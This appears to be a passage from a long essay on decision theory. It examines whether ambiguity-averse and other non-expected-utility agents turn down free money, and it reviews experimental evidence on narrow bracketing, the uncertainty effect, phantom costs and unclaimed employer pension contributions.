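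### Changing beliefs to fit the plan

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed keeping plans another way, by updating the agent's beliefs so that its original plan still looks best. The update therefore depends on the whole decision tree and on that plan.

The maxmin agent will keep its ticket instead of taking $40 only if the lowest chance it gives to heads is at least 40%. It could achieve this by discarding every probability of rain below 40% if it hears that the coin and the rain match, and every probability of rain above 60% if it hears that they differ. It then keeps the ticket after either answer, and takes the $5.

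But neither answer is evidence about the rain. An agent that held a tails ticket would have to make the opposite adjustments, so two agents that started with the same opinions would end up disagreeing about the rain because they held different tickets. Adjusting opinions this way is close to the proposal that an agent should narrow its opinions to fit its bets, which Elga rejected because choices aren't evidence.

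*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) illustrates the drawback of keeping plans with an investment example. A third of the balls in an urn are black, and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent may first pay a fee to receive $10 if the drawn ball is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, chooses whether to bet on black or red to win $10.

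| Plan | Worst-case value before the fee |
|---|---|
| Don't invest, bet on black | $3.33 |
| Don't invest, bet on red | $0 |
| Invest, bet on black | $3.33 |
| Invest, bet on red | $6.67 |

These values are for a maxmin agent that treats any mixture of red and yellow as possible. If it keeps to its best plan, it bets on red after investing and on black after not investing. Yet it bets only after learning that the ball isn't yellow, which means the investment has already paid nothing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this with letting sunk costs affect a decision, an error that economics teachers try to train out of their students.

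The comparison is slightly unfair, because the size of the fee does not affect which colour the agent bets on. It would bet on red even if it had got the yellow bet for free. Its choice depends on the money it would have received if the ball had been yellow. It is still odd for that money to matter once the agent knows that the ball is black or red, particularly as nobody in this case could complain as Ben could.

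### Gustafsson's dilemma

In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson raises a more general problem for resolute choice, which Elliott Thornley summarised in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*. If the agent still prefers to do something else when the time comes to carry out the plan, it acts against its own preferences by carrying it out, which seems irrational. If it no longer prefers something else, its preferences have changed, and showing that the new preferences are safe doesn't defend the old ones.

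The maxmin agent faces this choice after it hears the answer. It can keep a ticket it values at less than $40, or it can change its beliefs or carry a balance so that it values the ticket more.

McClennen defended resolute choice on practical grounds. He argued that an agent that can carry out its plans does better by its own standards than one that must plan around the choices it expects to make later. That is true here, since the resolute agent ends up $5 richer in every state than the sophisticated one. Even after hearing the answer, the resolute agent has reason to be glad it is resolute. But by then it already has the $5, and it would do better still by its present standards if it abandoned the plan. McClennen's argument gives the agent a good reason to become resolute, but that isn't obviously a reason to keep the ticket.

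Lara Buchak has also appealed to resolute choice to answer arguments of this kind. In the 2026 discussion, a reader recalled her comparison between taking a risk and distributing goods among a group of people. Just as we may care about equality between people as well as the total, an agent might care about how its possible future selves compare. This helps to explain why an agent would rank whole plans without simply averaging over their results, but not why it should go on caring about selves that can no longer exist.

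*On The Independence Axiom* tries to avoid both halves of the dilemma with an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, as a research programme called ergodicity economics recommends. The agent's preference always concerns its whole path through life, so the preference never changes and never conflicts with the plan.

One commenter pointed out that an expected-utility agent also sticks to its plan. To show that the growth-maximising agent gives up consequentialism, the author would need a case in which it follows its plan even though it would choose differently if it evaluated the remaining options afresh. Another commenter argued that the agent behaves like an expected-utility agent with logarithmic utility. The author replied that the two agents behave alike when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, but not when they are fixed sums, because the growth-maximiser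 is then indifferent to risk. The commenter doubted that someone trying to grow their wealth should be indifferent to a bet that could cost them half of it.

Scott Garrabrant suggested a more direct reply in 2022. He argued that every defence of expected utility he knew of assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where you would have observed something else. An agent that rejects this assumption can keep caring about the whole plan without acting against its preferences or changing them.

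This position is consistent, but it describes a different agent from the one that refused the $5. We stipulated that the maxmin agent would prefer $40 to its ticket after either answer. If we had specified only its initial preferences, the description would also have fit Garrabrant's kind of agent, which takes the money.

Gustafsson's dilemma is much weaker against the inertia agent, which has no preference against adding Bet B once it holds Bet A. The agent can therefore carry out the plan without changing its preferences or acting against them, but Elga's Sally case still raises the question of why it should do so.

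### Avoiding information or wanting commitment

An agent that isn't resolute can still be sophisticated. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought that sophistication would keep an ambiguity-averse agent from making dominated choices, but objected that it would also make the agent avoid information.

Suppose an agent facing the same urn already has the bet that pays $10 on yellow. It can add a bet on black or red now, or wait until it hears whether the ball is yellow. If it chooses now, it picks red, which gives the two bets together a worst-case value of $6.67. If it waits and hears that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, while the chance of red could be zero, so it will choose black. Evaluated now, that plan has a worst-case value of $3.33, so the agent chooses red at once.

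Siniscalchi replied that the agent doesn't dislike the information. If it could bind itself to red, it would be indifferent between choosing now and waiting. It chooses now because that is the only way to make sure of red, even though it means going without the information. The agent that refused $5 fits this account, since it would accept the money if its ticket were also locked.

This explains the behaviour well, but the agent still turns down free money. Suppose someone adds $1 to the offer to wait. The agent still chooses red now, because if it waited it would choose black, with a worst-case value of $4.33. It gets nothing if the ball is black and $10 otherwise, whereas waiting and then choosing red would have given it $1 and $11. So with the small payment added, the sophisticated agent in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example of avoiding information makes a dominated choice.

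Siniscalchi holds that rational preferences must not lead to strictly dominated choices, and he rejects naive planning partly for that reason. He could defend the sophisticated agent by saying that waiting and then choosing red was never available to it. This defence depends, as with Elga's bets, on whether an agent's own later choice can make an option unavailable.

The two sides also disagreed about how to tell whether a preference is rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein adopted a test on which a choice is irrational if the agent would regret it after someone explained the problem without adding any new facts. They compared Ellsberg's choices with the mistake of judging an event less likely than one of its own special cases, which people usually recognise once someone explains it. Siniscalchi accepted the test, but argued that if an agent thinks its preferences through and keeps them, any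 remaining embarrassment is the theorist's.

The agent that refuses $5 might well pass this test. If we showed it that it could have had $5 more in every state, it could reply that it already knew this and knew it would sell the ticket, and that it would have paid for a lock to prevent the sale if anyone had offered one.

### A succession of expected-utility selves

Since the agent's later choices cause the trouble, we might try to explain its refusal by treating the agent as a series of expected-utility agents, each of which makes one choice. They all value money in proportion to its amount, but they have different beliefs.

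This reproduces the refusal of $5. The first self, which answers the offer, gives heads a 50% chance. If the coin and the rain match, the next self thinks rain has a 10% chance, and if they differ, it thinks rain has a 90% chance. Either way, it gives heads a 10% chance and swaps the ticket for $40. The first self expects this, so it compares $50 with $45 and refuses the payment.

No single set of beliefs updated by Bayes' rule could give these selves their probabilities. An agent's probability for heads before the answer must be an average of its probabilities after each possible answer. Here both later probabilities are 10%, so the earlier one would have to be 10% too.

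Changing the beliefs or the utility function doesn't help. Let T be what the ticket pays, and let u be any utility function that rises with money. The choices would require:

Refusing the $5: E[u(T)] > u(45)

Swapping after either answer: u(45) ≥ E[u(T + 5) | answer]

The second line holds for both answers, so it also holds on average, and u(45) is at least E[u(T + 5)]. E[u(T + 5)] is greater than E[u(T)] because the agent would have $5 more in every state. So u(45) is greater than E[u(T)], which contradicts the first line.

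The inertia agent's selves are even harder to combine, because the one that refuses Bet A might give H an 80% chance and the one that refuses Bet B might give it 10%, even though the agent learns nothing between the offers.

For the rank-dependent agent, the selves must also use probabilities that differ from the known ones, which are 50% for tails and 80% for the ticket paying if the toss lands heads. Before the toss, a self that used 25% and about 75% instead would score the options as the agent does. After heads, the next self would have to lower that 75% to 64%.

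This doesn't count as a reduction in the sense used here, which requires one utility function and one probability function updated by Bayes' rule. Relaxing that requirement would make reductions too easy. For any single offer that isn't free money, some belief can justify refusing it, so if each choice may have its own self with its own beliefs, almost any series of refusals will fit. We would also need the maxmin rule to work out what each new self believes. The mean-variance agent's refusal of the free ticket would still not fit, because no belief justifies it.

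Some real cases work like this. Suppose you must leave your ticket with a gloomy colleague who will sell it for $40 if anyone mentions the weather. You might sensibly refuse an offer of $5 to let someone mention it. But the $5 isn't free money, because accepting it gives someone else control of your ticket. If the selves are separate agents, each one maximises expected utility and none turns down free money. A single agent made up of those selves does turn down free money, but it doesn't maximise expected utility.

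## Whether people turn down free money, and why

A person facing two choices at once may answer them as if two people with different tastes were choosing. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 150 university students a pair of decisions about imaginary money and told them to look at both before answering.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
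|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 for certain | 84% |
| First | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: lose $750 for certain | 13% |
| Second | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Neither popular answer looks strange on its own. Choosing A gives up $10 on average to avoid a risk, and choosing D takes a risk but loses no more on average than C. But 73% of the students chose both A and D, which gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose both B and C, which gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman offered these two combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

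The pattern also appeared when some participants played for real money. In a version with 126 new participants, the sums were a fiftieth of the original ones and one participant in ten played for money. Of the 126, 60% chose A and D, and 6% chose B and C.

### Whether the $10 was free

If a single draw settled both gambles, so that B paid out exactly when D lost nothing, a person who chose B and C would be $10 better off whatever happened. With separate draws there are four cases.

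| B would win | D would lose | Chance | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3/16 | −$760 | $250 |
| Yes | No | 1/16 | $240 | $250 |
| No | Yes | 9/16 | −$760 | −$750 |
| No | No | 3/16 | $240 | −$750 |

In the last case, the person who chose A and D ends up $990 ahead, so the extra $10 is not free money in the strict sense. Choosing A and D is more like refusing to swap a 1/2 chance of a prize for a 5/6 chance. No expected-utility agent that accepted the odds and liked money would refuse that swap.

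Doubting the stated odds could still give someone a reason to choose A and D. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and suspects that B wins only 23% of the time and that D loses only 74% of the time. They should choose A, because B is worth $230 to them, and D, because it loses $740 on average. But these doubts would also make A and D the better total, with an average loss of $500 compared with $520 for B and C, and nobody chose A and D when the totals were shown. The doubts could therefore explain the original choices only if they disappeared once the options were added together.

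Tversky and Kahneman's more believable explanation is that people evaluate each decision separately, and avoid risk when they stand to gain but take risks when they stand to lose. A gain of $240 feels more than a quarter as good as a gain of $1,000, while a loss of $750 feels more than three-quarters as bad as a loss of $1,000.

### The same choices for real money

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment at University College London with pounds instead of dollars. In the paid version, A was a sure £2.40 and D risked a loss of £10, so people who chose A and D gave up 10p. The instructions said that all draws were independent. Participants learned a day beforehand that they would get £22 for turning up, which was meant to make them feel that any losses came out of their own money.

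| Version | Participants | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, real money | 53 | 28% |
| Two decisions, same sums, imaginary | 44 | 34% |
| Two decisions, sums 100 times larger, imaginary | 48 | 54% |
| One decision between the four totals, real money | 45 | 0% |

The 28% could still be expected-utility maximisers who dislike arithmetic and didn't think 10p was worth the trouble of adding up. The larger imaginary amounts don't settle this, since imaginary money gives nobody a reason to make an effort. But the addition is short, both decisions were on the same sheet, and the participants had come to the laboratory to make them.

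Rabin and Weizsäcker also put hypothetical choices to a representative sample of Americans. With the original problem in dollars, 66% of 88 people chose A and D, compared with 6% of 86 people who saw the totals. Respondents who could solve three mathematical problems did only slightly better than the rest. In one other pair of decisions, 29% of people chose the dominated option even when they saw the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this.

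Re-describing the outcomes so that a person cares about the result of each decision as well as the total would not easily explain these choices. Some economists think people feel pleasure or pain at each piece of news about their money, which could make it reasonable to treat risks separately when their results arrive at different times. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that the results here arrive together, so this doesn't help. The re-description would also have to explain why people stop caring about the separate results once they see the totals.

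These people therefore don't maximise the expected utility of their total winnings. They resemble the myopic agents that refused both of Elga's bets, except that the decision they ignore is on the same page rather than in the future.

### What separate judgement costs

A person can make this mistake without having a special attitude to losses. Suppose someone makes two decisions involving only gains and judges each by the square root of what it pays.

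| Decision | Gamble (even chances) | Sure sum as good as the gamble | Sure sum on offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 or $100 | $25 | $26 | The sure $26 |
| Second | $300 or $400 | $348.21 | $348 | The gamble |

She ends up with an even chance of $326 or $426. If she had made the opposite choices, she would have had an even chance of $348 or $448, so she has given up $22 at the same odds.

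This works because the gambles differ only by an extra $300, but she will pay very different amounts to avoid them. She would give up $25 of average winnings to avoid the first and only $1.79 to avoid the second. Someone can therefore overcharge her for safety on the first gamble and offer it on the second at a much lower price, which she will turn down.

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that the same trick works on anyone who judges independent choices separately, if the amount they would pay to avoid some gamble changes when every payoff goes up or down by the same sum. The trick never needs more than two choices. The proof assumes only that the person can compare all gambles, prefers more money to less, and can name, for each gamble, a sure sum that is just as good. They may maximise expected utility within each decision, but the proof doesn't assume it. A related result covers people who mostly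 look at the total but give a little weight to each decision separately. Unless their utility function has one particular shape, they too will make a dominated pair of choices in some situation.

Among expected-utility agents that judge independent gambles separately, the only ones that never make a dominated pair of choices are those whose caution doesn't depend on how much they stand to gain. These include the agent that values money in proportion to its amount and the cautious agent from the urn example, with utility −e^(−0.1m).

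It did miss a sure 99 cents when it judged the three tickets on Ellsberg's urn one at a time, because they all depended on the same ball. When gambles can depend on each other, anyone who judges them separately and isn't risk-neutral will make a dominated set of choices in some series of offers. Rabin and Weizsäcker derive this from an older theorem about Dutch books. So a person who knew about several offers but judged each one alone could turn down free money while following expected utility in each decision.

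Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated from the survey answers that people made about 89% of their decisions separately, and that someone with typical tastes could lose about $183 in a single pair of choices with payoffs between −$1,550 and $2,500. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same tastes. They didn't study how often such pairs of choices come up in ordinary life.

### Prices below the worst prize

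Other experiments use single offers, so people don't have to add anything up. Gneezy, List and Wu reported in *The Uncertainty Effect* (2006) that people value some gambles less than the worst prize they could win. In one comparison, people would pay an average of $26.10 for a $50 bookshop certificate, but a different group would pay only $16.12 for a gamble with a 50% chance of a $50 certificate and a 50% chance of a $100 one.

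A person who gave both answers would, at a price of $20, buy the certificate but refuse the gamble, even though the gamble always pays a certificate at least as good. This is the same pattern as the mean-variance agent's refusal of the free ticket, so no belief about the chances or attitude to risk can explain it.

The two answers came from different people, but the experimenters assigned them to the groups at random. If everyone valued the gamble at no less than its worst prize, the group that priced the gamble should have given the higher average, apart from chance differences. In *Direct Risk Aversion* (2009), Uri Simonsohn estimated that at least 62% of participants showed the effect, and that they valued gambles at 65% of the worse prize on average. In case the smaller certificate had looked better without the larger one for comparison, he also told people who were pricing the smaller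 one about the larger one, but the effect remained.

One experiment did compare each person's own answers. *How certain is the uncertainty effect?* (Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues, 2009) describes a 2008 web study by Doron Sonsino. People bid for prizes such as a weekend holiday or a gourmet dinner, and then bid for lotteries between pairs of those prizes while able to see their earlier bids. In almost 12% of cases, they bid less for a lottery than for either of its prizes, and 27% of people did so at least once. The auctions had only about a 5% chance of counting, so some of these bids may have been careless.

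### Misreading the gamble

People may also have misunderstood the offer. Someone who reads "a 50% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of $100" might imagine two separate draws, with a chance of losing both. A low price would be sensible given that belief.

Rydval and colleagues tried to rule out this possibility by showing people the gamble. An experimenter put two bookshop certificates in a bag and demonstrated how a participant would draw one without looking. In all three versions of the experiment, including one with real money, people would pay more for a draw from the bag than others would pay for the worse certificate.

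In one experiment, Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen tested whether people had understood the gamble. Only 29–43% passed when the description resembled the original, compared with 69–87% when it mentioned a coin or a spinner. The effect seemed to occur only among people who failed. But Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2016), in *When Risk is Weird*, re-examined that experiment's raw data and found that a substantial share of participants did show the effect. In Simonsohn's own experiment, 92% of people passed a multiple-choice test of the instructions.

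More recent evidence suggests that misunderstanding plays a larger role. Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, gave people a hypothetical choice between $25 in cash and an Amazon gift card. The table gives results from a sample of 814 people, who were divided between the versions shown and one other.

| The alternative to $25 in cash | Took the cash |
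|---|---|
| A $50 card for certain | 24% |
| A lottery with a 50% chance of a $50 card and a 50% chance of a $100 card | 40% |
| The same lottery, described by how many of every 100 players win each card | 21% |

Describing the lottery in terms of 100 players alone removed the effect. In an earlier sample, adding a sentence that guaranteed at least a $50 card cut the share taking the cash from about 62% to 45%, still above the 37% who took the cash over a sure $50 card.

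Ahler and Sood then offered real bonuses. The choice was between 25 cents in cash and a 50-cent card, or between the same cash and a coin toss for a 50-cent or $1 card. The share taking the cash fell from 64% to 48% when the coin toss replaced the certain card, which is the direction expected utility predicts. They attribute this to the use of real money, but the paid version also described the gamble as a coin toss, which may have made it clearer. The original experiment had used a coin toss with real stakes and still found the effect, so neither the real money nor the coin-toss description fully explains the result.

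How the question is asked matters too. Across seven studies, Moon and Nelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, trace the apparent dislike of risk to questions that ask people to name a price. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, offer a more general reason to distrust such prices. In their model, people make systematic errors when they value gambles because gambles are hard to compare with sums of money. A person might therefore name a price below the worst prize and still accept the gamble in a direct choice, so a low price doesn't show that they would turn the gamble down.

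It would help to have an independent test for whether an answer is a mistake or a real preference. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three such tests for risky choices. One is based on whether people have specific misconceptions, another on how confident they say they are, and the third on whether the same pattern appears in a related problem where it is clearly wrong. The three tests classified different choices as mistakes.

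### Paying to open a box

Mislavsky and Simonsohn noticed that the gambles in these experiments were odd purchases as well as risky ones. Shops don't usually toss a coin to decide what a gift card is worth, and nobody had told the participants why this seller would. To separate the oddness from the risk, they added odd purchases whose outcome was certain, such as paying to open a locked box with a known gift card inside.

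Their last study used real money. They recruited 219 people at a Wharton School laboratory and gave one in twenty $100 to spend. People would pay $38.70 on average for a $50 Amazon card, but only $30.47 to open a box they knew held the same card. When the box held a $50 card and a $100 card, and the buyer had to pick one without seeing its value, people would pay $39.24 on average.

When both purchases involved a box, people paid about $9 more for the chance of a better card, so they didn't value the gamble below its worst prize. The box itself lowered what they would pay, even when its contents were certain.

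In Mislavsky and Simonsohn's earlier studies with imaginary purchases, the odd step alone lowered what people would pay by two-thirds to three-quarters as much as the odd step and the risk together. They suspect that oddness also explains the rest of the drop, because tossing a coin or choosing between unlabelled cards adds another thing to explain. But they never tested a risky but otherwise ordinary purchase. If people would pay just as little for that, risk would still be part of the explanation.

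A buyer who would pay $35 for the card but not for the box seems to turn down a risk-free gain. An expected-utility agent could do this if it suspected a catch. For example, an agent that values every dollar equally and would pay $38.70 for the card will pay $30.47 for the box if it thinks there is a 21% chance of paying and getting nothing. An expected-utility agent could also dislike the box, as someone might dislike gifts, and offer a fixed amount less because of the nuisance.

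We can compare these two explanations by varying the size of the prize. In one of the imaginary studies, 604 people priced a Target gift card in one of several forms.

| How they would buy it | $50 card | $100 card |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | $43.50 | $86.49 |
| With a token to exchange for it | $31.64 | $65.93 |
| By paying to open a box | $29.44 | $51.47 |

The token lowers the value of the smaller card by about $12 and the larger one by about $21, while the box lowers them by about $14 and $35. These results don't fit a fixed nuisance, which would take the same amount off both cards. The token takes off 27% and 24% of the value, close to the constant share we would expect from a fixed suspicion of getting nothing. The box's share rises from 32% to 40%, so the suspicion would have to grow with the prize.

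Mislavsky and Simonsohn prefer to compare the effect to ambiguity aversion, which no single set of probabilities would fit. But they asked people only for buying prices, and a low buying price would also fit ordinary suspicion. As with a green ticket on Ellsberg's urn, we can't tell which explanation is right until we know what else the person would buy or sell. Mislavsky and Simonsohn also cite a separate experiment in which prices fell below the worst prize only when people were buying, not when they were selling.

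### Offers that seem too generous

People can refuse an offer more often when it pays more, because a larger payment can make them more suspicious. In *When People Reject Free Money*, Andrew Vonasch and colleagues (2024) found that fewer people would eat a stranger's cookie when the stranger also offered them $2 to eat it. They argue that people look for a reason for the generosity and, if they can't find one, imagine hidden drawbacks, which the researchers call phantom costs. A good reason for the generosity makes the offer attractive again.

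An expected-utility agent would also refuse if the extra $2 made it suspicious enough of the cookie. These refusals are among the easiest to reduce, because people change their answer when their beliefs about the offer change.

People may apply a similar rule to gambles. In most of the gambles they meet, a large prize comes with a small chance of winning it. *Too Good To Be True?*, a study of reactions to gambles that break this pattern, suggests that people judge a gamble by how well it fits the pattern as well as by its prizes and chances. The free ticket that the mean-variance agent refused would also break the pattern, so a person might refuse it for quite different reasons from the agent's.

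### Pension money left unclaimed

Suspicion is a poor explanation when the offer comes from a person's own employer and their colleagues already take it. Many American employers add money to a worker's retirement account in proportion to what the worker pays in. Younger workers have a reason not to pay in, because they may need the money before they can withdraw it without a penalty. Workers over 59½ can usually withdraw money penalty-free, so they could pay in, collect the employer's contribution and take their own money out again.

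James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, studied workers of this age at seven companies, all of whom had a secure right to the employer's contribution. At the average company, 36% of them paid in too little to collect the full contribution. They lost an average of 1.6% of their annual pay, or $507.

Apart from the paperwork, this is free money in the strict sense. The worker can take the gain whatever happens to the stock market, so no attitude to risk can explain turning it down. An expected-utility agent could turn it down if they found the paperwork as bad as losing $507, but few people would pay that much to avoid filling in a form.

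An agent could also leave the money because it didn't know about the rule, in which case it wouldn't have refused anything. Choi and colleagues tested this by sending some workers a survey that explained what they were losing. Those who completed it raised their contributions by only 0.67% of their pay, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason, though people can complete a survey without taking much of it in.

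Procrastination may explain more. Putting off the form for another week costs a worker about $10, and an hour of paperwork today may well seem worse than that. A worker who makes the same comparison every week never fills in the form and loses $507 a year. Each postponement looks reasonable by itself, as did each answer in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But an expected-utility agent with stable tastes would notice that waiting a week doesn't avoid the paperwork, and would either do it now or decide it was never worth doing.

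### Refusing information in the laboratory

None of these people had to follow anything like the maxmin rule to leave money behind. The experiment closest to the case of the agent that refused $5 to hear about a coin is in Christopher Kops and Illia Pasichnichenko's *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion* (2023). They gave people bets with unknown chances, in which one bet could offset the uncertainty of another, and tested how people valued information that would remove this protection.

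They found that such information can have a negative value for people, and that how someone values it is related to their attitude to unknown chances. Under expected utility, free information can't have a negative value unless hearing it is itself unpleasant. But a general dislike of hearing things wouldn't obviously be related to how people feel about Ellsberg's bets, so the relation they found favours ambiguity aversion as the explanation.

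Like the maxmin agent, such people should also turn down a small payment that comes with the information. The payment would be free money if they could have kept their original bets.
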